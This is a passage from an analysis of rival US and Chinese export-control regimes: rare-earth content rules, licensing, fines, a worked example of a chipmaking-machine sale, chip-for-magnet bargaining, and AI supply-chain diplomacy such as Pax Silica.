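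| Record against foreign firms | Fines, including on Bosch and Exyte | Warnings and listings, but no known fine for a resale abroad |

### Comparing 0.1% with 25%

The general American threshold is 250 times as high as China's, but that doesn't make the Chinese rule 250 times stricter, because the two percentages count different things. The American share includes every American part, such as a chip, laser or valve, that would need a licence for the product's destination. The Chinese share includes only the 13 listed materials and, on the narrower reading, applies only to magnets, sputtering targets and parts that contain the magnets.

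These materials are also cheap. The $200 motor module contains 50 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, or 0.25% of its value, and would need $50 worth to reach the American threshold of 25%. Even the bare magnets, at 6.25%, would be far below it. Zhu Junwei, an international relations scholar at the Chinese think tank Grandview Institution, described the controlled rare earths as having "relatively low monetary value", according to Insurance Journal (2025). Zhu's point was that restricting them costs China little. Their low value also explains why a Chinese rule based on value needs a very low threshold to affect manufactured goods.

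For other products the American rule is much stricter. One $5 American chip can bring a $10 million chipmaking machine bound for China under American controls. Even if Announcement 61 covered complete machines, the same machine would need to contain $10,000 of listed Chinese material to reach the threshold.

MOFCOM is right that American thresholds go down to 0%, but some Chinese thresholds do too. Announcement 61 sets no minimum for listed goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology. MOFCOM's comparison of the two control lists' lengths is weaker evidence of Chinese restraint, because an entry can cover anything from a single compound to a whole class of machines.

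The destination often matters more than the percentage. Under the American rules, a Dutch company shipping a machine to Belgium can leave many American parts out of its calculation because those parts need no licence for Belgium. Under Announcement 61, the same company would need a Chinese licence to send listed magnets there.

### Getting a licence or an answer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. MOFCOM has a deadline of 45 working days, or about 63 calendar days, with many exceptions. There seems to be no published Chinese average to compare with the American one.

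By June 2025, European car suppliers had filed hundreds of requests under the April controls, some of them hundreds of pages long, and had received licences for only about a quarter. Many of the rest were presumably still pending rather than refused. Adam Dunnett of the European Chamber of Commerce in China credited MOFCOM with adding staff and working long hours. But he told Reuters that officials were often too cautious about plainly commercial uses, and that some companies had to hand over sensitive information about their intellectual property.

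MOFCOM can make licensing much easier if it wants to. Under the 2024 regulation, as translated by CSET, a general licence lasts up to three years and covers repeated shipments to one or more customers. The White House announced in November 2025 that China would issue such licences for rare earths and several other materials, for American users and their suppliers. Pillsbury found no mention of these licences in MOFCOM's announcements. In October 2026 a MOFCOM spokesperson offered to keep easing rare-earth licensing for Europe and hoped that Europe would help with licences for Chinese entities in return (Global Times, *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses*, 2026). A European magnet buyer may therefore wait longer because of a dispute over licences for Chinese entities.

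American licensing also changes with politics. By BIS's count, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. BIS granted only 16 new licences for listed companies from April to December 2025.

Companies can find out what the American rules require more easily than what the Chinese rules require. CISA notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offers an online tool for checking whether a foreign-made item falls under its regulations. BIS also answered 35,516 phone and email enquiries in fiscal year 2025. But BIS states that companies may not treat its classification rulings or advisory opinions as decisions that an item is subject to the regulations.

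Reuters counted 43 public enquiries about export control compliance on MOFCOM's website from 2019 to 2024, and 135 in 2025 alone, according to Inside Retail's *Why are China's rare earth controls rattling exporters* (2026). Makers of pill boxes and printed billboards asked whether their magnets needed a licence. Officials gave formulaic replies that did not settle the question for any individual product. Exporters can also ask privately, so some may have received better answers.

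Both countries offer only limited appeals against a refused licence. Article 41 of China's Export Control Law allows administrative reconsideration, normally by MOFCOM itself, and makes the result final. An American applicant can appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, but the Export Control Reform Act excludes most BIS decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. Companies have more opportunity to contest a fine. In the United States they can demand a hearing before an administrative law judge, and in China, Article 41 does not rule out a lawsuit over one.

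### American fines and officers abroad

BIS has made foreign companies pay for breaking its rules. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, its head, Kessler (2026), told Congress about a $36 million settlement with Bosch, the German engineering group, after microelectronics and car software went to a company on the Entity List. Bosch has also had trouble with China's rare-earth licensing, which its spokesperson described in May 2025 as "complex and time-consuming" for its suppliers.

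BIS also fined Exyte, a German engineering company, over transfers of ordinary EAR99 goods inside China. Exyte had investigated the transfers, reported them voluntarily and cooperated with BIS. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99 Related Violations in China* (2026) points out that a company can be liable for causing such a transfer even when a distributor carries it out.

Companies like these would rather pay than refuse, because they sell in the United States, use its banks and need American technology. A small trader in Dubai with none of those ties has less reason to pay, though BIS can still try to cut it off from American goods.

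American companies received the largest recent penalties. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment that went to a company on the Entity List, and Cadence Design Systems paid $95 million over chip-design software and hardware. BIS describes the Applied Materials penalty as the legal maximum. If that means twice the value of the sales, they were worth about $126 million. China's formula fines exporters five to ten times their illegal turnover, so the same sales would bring a fine of $630 million to $1.26 billion. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that the BIS enforcement official David Peters considers the American limits too low to deter offenders.

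BIS also checks on buyers in person. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after the goods had arrived. Officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. In July 2026 Kessler said there were 25 enforcement officials abroad. If there were as many in fiscal 2025, each did about 65 checks, or more than one a week. At that pace an officer can confirm that a machine is where the buyer promised, but can hardly keep monitoring it. A buyer in China also needs MOFCOM's consent before admitting an American inspector.

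Kessler complained that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and asked Congress to fund 669 enforcement positions instead of 299, including 65 officials abroad. He was arguing for a larger budget, but some evidence supports his complaint. Prosecutors accuse three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. Total penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, while indictments rose only from 112 to 162, so a few big cases probably explain most of the increase in penalties. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had grown from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in 2024 without a long-term workforce plan.

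### Chinese refusals, listings and arrests

MOFCOM's export control bureau had about 30 staff when the April 2025 rare-earth controls began, and about 60 two months later. Personnel records from June 2024 showed only three senior officials who could approve permits. For 2026, Inside Retail reports, the ministry as a whole advertised 45 posts that could involve export control work, compared with 11 in both 2022 and 2023. Bloomberg's *China's Export Control Taskforce Adds Most Headcount Since 2022* (2025) counted at least five posts for the bureau itself.

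The bureau's 60 staff are not directly comparable with BIS's 299 enforcement positions, because much of their work is licensing, customs officers police the border, and MOFCOM can delegate some tasks to provincial governments. Still, few people were available to license trade between foreign countries. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, argued in October 2025 that China had lacked the staff to run even the April system, and that Announcement 61 would multiply the work by a thousand (transcript in Buyside Digest, *Bessent Floats Longer Tariff Truce for China Rare Earth Delay*). That figure was rhetorical, but even a much smaller increase would have caused long delays unless MOFCOM had exempted most goods or issued general licences.

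China's power is greatest over people inside China. In May 2026 the authorities in Dalian detained two Japanese employees of a major Japanese company on suspicion of smuggling controlled goods, reportedly related to rare earths. Morgan Lewis' *Recent China Export Control Actions Signal Active Enforcement for Rare Earths* (2026) calls this one of the first known detentions of foreigners over such an allegation. Before 2026, cases involving controlled goods were rare among Japanese-funded companies in China, according to Zhong Lun's *Six Compliance Signals Reflected in Customs Administrative Penalties for High-value Cases*. Smuggling out of China is an ordinary border offence, but a Japanese company with staff in Dalian still has to consider their safety when its Rotterdam office resells Chinese metal.

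Chinese companies face prosecution too. Global Neighbours' *China steps up enforcement of critical mineral export controls* reports that Puyang Refractories disclosed that prosecutors had indicted it for labelling more than 1,240 tonnes of natural flake graphite as ordinary powder. The graphite was for the company's own subsidiaries abroad.

Since July 2026 MOFCOM has also asked the public to report violations involving strategic minerals, including evasion through third countries. According to Global Times' *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations* (2026), informants who give their names may receive rewards, and exporters who report themselves can expect lighter penalties. Tips could help MOFCOM more than a dozen extra licensing officers would, because a reseller's former employee or competitor may know where the minerals went. The ministry said the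 system draws on international experience, and BIS has long encouraged companies to report their own violations.

MOFCOM's main tool against companies it cannot raid is its restricted-party list. It listed seven EU entities on 24 April 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *China includes EU entities in export control list*. It added 14 more in July, including the Italian motor manufacturer Lafert, according to Thomson Reuters' *China adds EU entities export control list*. Both times it prohibited foreigners from passing them Chinese-origin dual-use items. CTILS's *China's Export Control and Counter-Sanctions Regime* describes the July listing as China's fastest reciprocal response so far, at roughly 24 hours. Investigating 14 companies takes longer than that, so officials must have prepared the names in advance or chosen them for reasons other than their conduct.

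### The two governments' arguments

On 15 October 2025, Greer called the new Chinese rules a "global supply chain power grab" and "economic coercion of every country in the world", according to Washington Examiner's *Bessent and Greer play 'good cop, bad cop' with China trade war* (2025). Axios' *Bessent says China "can't be trusted" as trade fight escalates* (2025) reports that Greer also accused China of breaking the Geneva agreement, under which Washington had lowered tariffs in return for access to rare earths. Bessent added that the United States and its allies would "neither be commanded nor controlled".

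Greer said a company would need China's approval to sell a Korean-made phone to Australia or an American-made car to Mexico, because of the rare earths in their chips. The examples don't fit the rule's text well, because finished chips are not on its list. The phone could be covered only through its magnets, and only on a broad reading. An $800 phone would also have to contain at least 80 cents' worth of listed Chinese material. But Greer was right that the rule could require Beijing's permission for trade between two countries that have no dispute with China.

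MOFCOM called its October measures "normal actions" to improve its export control system in accordance with the law, and insisted that they were not bans. It accused the United States of a "double standard", partly because of American "long-arm jurisdiction" over chips and chipmaking equipment. *China imposes stringent export controls on core rare earth technologies* (Zhong, 2025) reports that the ministry also described controls on rare earths as common international practice. That is a fair defence of licensing at the border, but the obvious precedent for licensing sales between foreign countries is the American practice that MOFCOM condemns.

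The charge of inconsistency is partly fair to both governments, since the American rule on Huawei also requires foreign factories to ask permission for sales abroad. American officials could reply that their rules target particular buyers and dangerous uses, whereas Announcement 61 covered civilian trade in general. The difference is real but smaller than Greer implied. The Huawei rule covers chips for ordinary phones, the Exyte case concerned ordinary goods, and an exporter now needs an American licence to send advanced chips to a Malaysian data centre that serves a Japanese bank.

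China could have called its rule a countermeasure and promised to drop it once Washington dropped its own. It could then have used the rule in retaliation while consistently opposing rules of that type. Insurance Journal reports, citing a source briefed on the Geneva talks, that Chinese officials privately accepted that the April rare-earth controls were countermeasures. In public they called the controls non-discriminatory. By presenting extraterritorial licensing as a normal part of its own system, China gave up the argument that such licensing is wrong in principle, though it can still object to how the United States uses it.

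Governments and companies elsewhere have less reason to care which country first applied its export controls abroad. CISTEC objected that the content rule in the 2017 Chinese draft went beyond what the international regimes had agreed, and that objection applies equally to the American rule. South Korean companies have faced demands from both governments. In 2025, Beijing reportedly sent them warning letters, and BIS began requiring licences for American chipmaking equipment going to Korean-owned plants in China.

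### How much China has copied

Some Chinese commentators openly acknowledge the borrowing. Li Xing, a professor at the Guangdong Institute for International Strategies, told Reuters that China's use of rare earths as leverage was "completely learned from the West – especially the US". Cheng Hui, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, defended the technology controls mainly as a way to keep China at the top of the global value chain. This industrial argument fits awkwardly with MOFCOM's emphasis on non-proliferation.

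*China's New Export Control Regulations* (Geopolitechs, 2024), written the day China released the 2024 regulation, was more doubtful. Article 49 leaves the decision to MOFCOM and uses the Chinese term 参照, roughly "refer to", for how foreign companies should follow the rules. Chinese drafting guidance generally reserves this term for matters that a law does not cover directly but that are logically related. The newsletter concluded that the controls would fall somewhere between law and policy. An American rule, by contrast, applies to any company that meets its conditions, whether or not BIS has noticed the company.

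The two sets of rules still share much of their wording. Besides the triggers and the 50% figure, Geopolitechs compares the letters to South Korean companies with the notices BIS uses to tell individual companies that a licence requirement applies to them. It also considers the chip descriptions in Announcement 61 nearly identical to American ones. This is true of the 14-nanometre limit for logic chips, but the limit for flash memory is 128 layers in the American rules and 256 in the Chinese ones.

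China modelled the design of its rules on US practice, but the two sets of rules do different things. The American chip rules are meant to keep a capability from particular countries and companies. Geopolitechs credits them with effectively preventing ASML and Tokyo Electron from selling advanced chipmaking equipment to Chinese customers, although Dutch and Japanese controls also played a part. Announcement 61 would have let most civilian trade continue, but only with MOFCOM's permission, and its two most ambitious clauses have never applied. China has restricted supply mainly through ordinary licensing at its own border, which it could do without an American model.

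The United States also gets help from other governments. BIS reports that several countries have promised in trade agreements to align their export controls with American ones and to coordinate enforcement, though it admits that gaps remain for chipmaking equipment. China has no comparable group of countries that license rare earths on its behalf, so it must rely on companies' fear of losing supplies.

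Geopolitechs called Article 49 a "double-edged sword" because other countries could replicate much of China's supply chain if they worked together, while the American rules depend on technology that is hard to replace quickly. A magnet maker that needs Beijing's permission for every foreign sale has a good reason to pay more for dysprosium from outside China.

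## What two rival systems mean for a state policing AI supply chains

If the truce lapses on 10 January 2027, some companies will need both governments' permission for a single sale. Suppose a South Korean toolmaker agrees to supply a $5 million etching machine, which cuts circuit patterns into silicon, to a chip plant in Malaysia. A Chinese company on the American Entity List owns 60% of the plant. The machine contains $1.5 million of American parts of a kind that needs a licence for Malaysia, and its motors contain $400 of Chinese dysprosium. The contract also includes spare motors, which are priced at $1,000 each and contain $2 of Chinese dysprosium apiece.

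### One machine, two applications

American parts make up 30% of the machine's value, which is above the general threshold of 25%, so the machine is subject to American rules. If the Affiliates Rule is back in force, the toolmaker needs a licence from BIS because of who owns the plant, even if it could otherwise send such a machine to Malaysia without one.

The dysprosium makes up 0.008% of the machine's value but 0.2% of a spare motor's. On the most natural reading of Announcement 61, the toolmaker can ship the machine without asking MOFCOM but needs a MOFCOM licence for the spare motors. If a Japanese company makes the motors, it also needs a licence to export them to South Korea, and the toolmaker can't build anything until they arrive.

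BIS can stop the sale when the machine is ready to ship, while MOFCOM can stop it months earlier by refusing the Japanese supplier a license. If MOFCOM refuses a license only for the spare motors, the toolmaker may deliver the machine but will struggle to keep it running. The toolmaker could replace $250,000 worth of American parts to bring the American share down to exactly 25%, which is outside the de minimis rule, although a foreign direct product rule might still apply. It could also use motors with less than $1 worth of Chinese dysprosium, which would fall below the Chinese threshold but would still be controlled if their maker had used Chinese magnet technology.

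A different buyer would change the result more than a different machine.

| Buyer | American licence for the machine | Chinese licence for the spare motors |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian plant, 60% owned by a listed Chinese company | Yes, under the Affiliates Rule | Yes |
| The listed company's own plant in Shenzhen | Yes | No, because Announcement 61 does not cover exports to China |
| Civilian plant in Germany | Probably not, since few of the American parts would need a licence for Germany | Yes |
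| Japanese laboratory on China's restricted-party list | Probably not | Yes, and MOFCOM would refuse it in principle |

Only the Malaysian sale needs both licences, and MOFCOM would have little reason to refuse it because the plant is mostly Chinese-owned. American officials would mainly refuse sales that help Chinese companies, while Chinese officials would mainly refuse sales to foreign militaries and their suppliers. This difference is bad for the toolmaker, which would lose 20% of its sales if each government refused 10% and they never refused the same one, compared with 10% if they always refused the same ones.

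### Information and refusal

To get the American licence, the toolmaker would have to find out who owns the plant and tell BIS what the plant will do with the machine. MOFCOM would require its usual documents, including the sales contract and a technical description. Officials in Beijing could learn from a few years of such applications which foreign plants were expanding and whose equipment they preferred.

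The usual theory for this comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), in which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that much of the world economy runs through networks where a few hubs handle most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). A licence requirement gives a state both powers, because applicants must give officials information and officials can refuse them.

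Farrell and Newman also expected some states to respond by withdrawing from the networks and others by trying to "turn network effects back on their more powerful adversaries". Soon after the October 2025 rules came out, Farrell argued that China had done the latter by closely copying the United States. He compared MOFCOM's demands for information with the US Commerce Department's 2021 request for details of stocks, demand and deliveries from chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC. Answering was voluntary, but the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that companies that did not comply would leave her "no choice".

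The worked example only partly fits Asia Times's description of the new situation as symmetrical, with Washington policing chips wherever companies make them and China policing minerals wherever they go. The American parts are valuable enough to bring the finished machine under US export controls. The Chinese material is cheap, and its share of the product's value falls at each stage of manufacture, so MOFCOM has the most power over companies near the start of the chain.

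### When cancelling the sale is not enough

A company that gets a licence from only one of the two governments can still obey both by cancelling the sale, though it loses money and perhaps a customer. This works in most cases where the two systems overlap, because export controls forbid sales and hardly ever require them.

China's ban on unapproved foreign inspections can create a true conflict, in which one state punishes what the other requires. If BIS lets the toolmaker sell to the plant in Shenzhen on condition that American officials can inspect the machine later, the plant breaks that condition by refusing the inspectors and breaks Chinese law by admitting them without approval. MOFCOM can end the conflict by approving the inspection, so it largely decides how often such conflicts arise.

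MOFCOM can also create conflicts deliberately. Rules it issued in January 2021 let it forbid Chinese companies to comply with a foreign law that it considers an unjustified restriction on their trade with third countries. If it forbade compliance with the Affiliates Rule, the toolmaker's subsidiary in Shanghai might break Chinese law by turning down an order from the Malaysian plant, and American law by accepting it.

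The technical description that MOFCOM wants could cause a milder problem. If it contains controlled American technology, sending it to Beijing might require an American export licence. The toolmaker could leave the technology out, but MOFCOM might then find the application incomplete. Farrell expected disputes over information to become more common, with chipmakers and other buyers of rare earths "caught between warring demands".

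### Chips for magnets

A government that imposes an export control alone can also lift it alone, so it may be tempted to trade it for concessions. In 2025 American officials seem to have introduced some controls mainly for that purpose. They accused China of breaking promises it had made in Geneva, then restricted exports of chip-design software, jet engine parts, chemicals and nuclear materials. According to Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, none of these measures seemed meant to last or based on national security, and Washington was using them to press China to approve rare-earth licences.

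China bargained in much the same way. Firstpost, citing Reuters' sources, reports that Chinese officials at the London talks in June 2025 appeared to tie progress on rare earths to American limits on AI chips. On 27 June, MOFCOM announced that it would approve eligible applications for rare earths and other controlled goods if the United States lifted certain restrictions, according to Caixin Global (2025).

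The best evidence of a trade involving AI chips concerns Nvidia's H20, a processor less powerful than the company's best. The United States restricted its sale to China in April 2025. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the London deal was not a "quid pro quo" and cited the H20 control as proof that the administration was getting stricter. The next month, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. Malay Mail (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Bessent now called the control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

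Two cabinet members said publicly that they had traded a chip control for magnets. But they said so after the decision, when they had reason to present a concession as a plan, and Bessent's earlier testimony suggests otherwise. Nvidia's chief executive had also met Trump a few days before the announcement. Rhodium Group, a research firm, attributes the reversal partly to Trump's taste for deals and Nvidia's persuasion, but also sees it as partly an implicit admission that Chinese pressure worked.

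The White House described the suspension of the Affiliates Rule as part of an exchange, although the legal texts do not mention one. Fortune (2025) reports that, by the White House's account, China agreed to pause its controls on rare-earth magnets, and the United States agreed in return to roll back its wider curbs on Chinese companies. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise concludes that Beijing persuaded the administration to cut tariffs and narrow some proposed export restrictions. It attributes this only partly to rare earths, because China had also stopped buying from American farmers.

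Both countries held back some goods in their trade negotiations. The day before the Busan summit, Trump said he would talk to Xi about Nvidia's B30A, a chip more powerful than the H20. White House officials and members of Congress objected, and the deal did not include the chip, as the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* (2025) notes. After the London talks, China had still not agreed to release certain specialised magnets for American fighter jets and missiles.

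In December 2025 Trump nevertheless approved sales of the H200, which is also more powerful than the H20. Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China* points out that the two governments were still working out the details of China's rare-earth licences, which gave Trump a reason to keep Xi on his side. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) also attributes the decision to fear of disrupted trade, but adds that the United States got little in return and that China did not want the chips. If that is right, the approval was a poor way to secure magnets, and Nvidia's interest in new sales seems to explain it at least as well.

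The controls that Washington gave up in 2025 were mostly recent. The design-software restrictions were weeks old, the H20 control three months and the Affiliates Rule about six weeks. The main exception was the H200 approval, which loosened a policy that went back to 2022. The much older Huawei rule stayed in place. A new control is easier to trade away because fewer companies have adapted to it and fewer officials have built their work around it.

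Trading away export controls in negotiations may also make it harder to get help from allies. The Dutch government could reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales for security if American officials call a similar restriction a bargaining chip.

### A new control during the truce

The remote-access rule is the best evidence that Chinese counter-controls don't stop a determined government. BIS filed it even though MOFCOM could have restored Announcement 61 with a one-sentence notice. China threatened countermeasures, but the Shenzhen summit still went ahead. According to Ng, both leaders were upbeat, and Trump said that as long as they were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem".

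The Chinese threat may still have had an effect. Washington kept the Affiliates Rule suspended, and that rule would have hit far more Chinese companies. BIS chose case-by-case review for remote access, whereas it had presumed denial for most help from Americans to advanced Chinese chip plants. The immediate costs also fell largely on data centres in Southeast Asia, so American carmakers and arms manufacturers that need Chinese magnets had less to fear. Nobody outside the government can know how many rules officials considered and dropped.

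China may also not have finished responding, since the truce runs out before the February deadline for existing data-centre operators.

Farrell argued in 2025 that China was better placed than the United States to use this kind of power. The National Security Council had lost more than half its staff, and he thought American policy depended too much on Trump's mood and the last person Trump had spoken to. A year later the council helped write a detailed rule with a numerical threshold, exemptions and a transition period, so American officials had kept more capacity than Farrell feared. His warning that governments often miss the indirect effects of such measures was better supported. When Nvidia told its partners to halt AI server shipments to Southeast Asia, this also affected Singapore, an American partner.

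Farrell also doubted that China would withdraw its October rules, and said the bureaucracy behind them would remain even if it did. MOFCOM suspended the rules within a month but kept Article 49, its licensing staff and its list of foreign buyers. In 2026 it used the same powers against Japan and European companies.

### Other mines and other chips

A state loses leverage as its customers find other suppliers or learn to do without. The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* argues that China's rare-earth controls will weaken in this way the more Beijing uses them. BMW and Renault already sell electric cars whose motors contain no rare earths.

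Mines outside China already produce almost a third of the world's rare earths, but separating the heavy elements is much harder. Australia's Lynas began producing dysprosium in Malaysia only in May 2025, followed by terbium in June. Magnet plants are also slow to build. In July 2025 MP Materials announced a Pentagon-backed expansion that would raise its capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, but it did not expect to start commissioning the new plant until 2028. China's position will therefore probably be weaker by the end of the decade, but that is little help to a company whose supplier might need a Chinese licence in January.

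The steep fall in American imports from China since the Busan deal is a poor measure of diversification, because some buyers may have drawn on existing stocks or bought finished magnets instead.

China can also slow its rivals by selling more. In May 2026 the White House announced an understanding with Beijing on easing rare-earth restrictions, but China's summary of the summit did not mention it. Industry experts quoted in S&P Global's *Rare earth trade détente could undermine Western investments* (2026) treated the announcement as political positioning. S&P Global adds that if China did ease its controls, billions of dollars of American government money in projects elsewhere could be at risk. A separation plant in Australia that is viable while Chinese dysprosium is scarce may lose money once supply recovers. Diversification therefore depends on governments and manufacturers continuing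 to pay more for non-Chinese supplies after the immediate danger has passed.

The same argument applies to American chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Chinese companies have expanded production since, but SemiAnalysis's estimates of restricted Nvidia chips in China and of cloud business lost to the remote-access rule suggest that demand for American hardware was still strong in late 2026. Chinese customers would hardly have risked buying restricted chips or rented so much computing capacity abroad if domestic chips had been plentiful and as good.

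Camba (2026) argues in *The Burn and the Choke* that semiconductor controls will outlast China's leverage over rare earths. That seems likely, because the chemistry of separating rare earths is well known and the main obstacles are money, time and pollution, although China's ban on exporting its processing technology makes them worse. An advanced chip plant needs hundreds of specialised machines from companies that have spent decades improving them. But American leverage also shrinks with use. The Economist cites China's response to the chip controls as an example of companies getting round restrictions.

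China may be able to prolong its leverage by using it selectively. Camba (2025), in *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis*, stresses that Beijing regulates exports rather than embargoing them as the Arab oil producers did, which lets it shape how other countries and firms adapt. A German carmaker that gets its licence after nine weeks has less reason to pay for an expensive alternative than one that gets no magnets.

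### What governments have agreed together

Some people conclude that only joint rules can last. Their best evidence is that Japan and the Netherlands also control chipmaking equipment, so Chinese chipmakers cannot avoid US controls by buying the most advanced machines from Tokyo Electron or ASML. If the Dutch government had refused to help, American officials would have had to rely on the foreign direct product rule and on ASML's fear of losing American parts.

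But a control can also last without allies. The Huawei rule, in place since 2020, has survived two changes of party in the White House. Joint controls do more to close off other sources of supply than to keep a control in place when policy changes.

The widest new effort at cooperation is Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, calls reliable supply chains "indispensable to our mutual economic security". The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes the initiative as novel but not the first of its kind, and leaves open whether it will work.

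On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the group's San Francisco Declaration. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on what needs protection, from chipmaking know-how and materials to ports, power grids and data networks. They also proposed five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security.

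The declaration, the group's newest agreement, creates no trade bans or treaty obligations, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, did not sign it. The day after Singapore signed, BIS filed the rule that named it as one of five countries with a higher than normal risk of chip diversion, so membership evidently does not protect a country from American controls.

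The group's funding is uncertain too. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had provided or the department had spent. The Silicon Highway, a separate project with up to $50 million, would use encrypted records and AI to check sensitive cargo, beginning in Panama. Applications closed on 20 August, but as of mid-November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm a recipient. Even if the system works, it would check goods in transit, so it would not show where a chip was a year after delivery.

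*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle" and argues that shutting China out will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive its members' companies of a market. The point about lost sales is fair, and it applies to Korean and Japanese toolmakers. But Chinese export licensing also raises costs, and it is one reason Japan and South Korea want other suppliers.

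In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American and Chinese summaries, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and the State Council calls it AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House had announced that both sides would use the American term. Berkowitz also notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other.

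In Shenzhen two months later, Trump said he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", BigGo Finance reports. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that progress was much easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to begin with farm trade.

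### Safety rules that depend on chip supply

Neither Pax Silica nor the US-China dialogue has yet produced a safety rule that governments could enforce through the supply of chips, such as a check on each chip's location or a limit on the largest training runs. The remote-access rule comes closest, because it makes data-centre operators measure the computing power they rent out and identify their customers. A regulator would need much the same information to enforce a limit on training runs.

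The rule has a different purpose, though. It applies because of where the customer or its parent company is headquartered, whatever precautions the customer takes with its models. An American company could train the same model on the same chips in Johor without a licence for remote access.

If the United States unilaterally used its chip controls to enforce a safety limit, the limit would cover only developers that need American chips, and their number would fall as Chinese chips improved. China could also treat the limit as another American restriction and ask for its removal in return for magnet exports. An American government that believed in the limit could refuse, but the H20 talks suggest that Chinese negotiators would at least have reason to ask.
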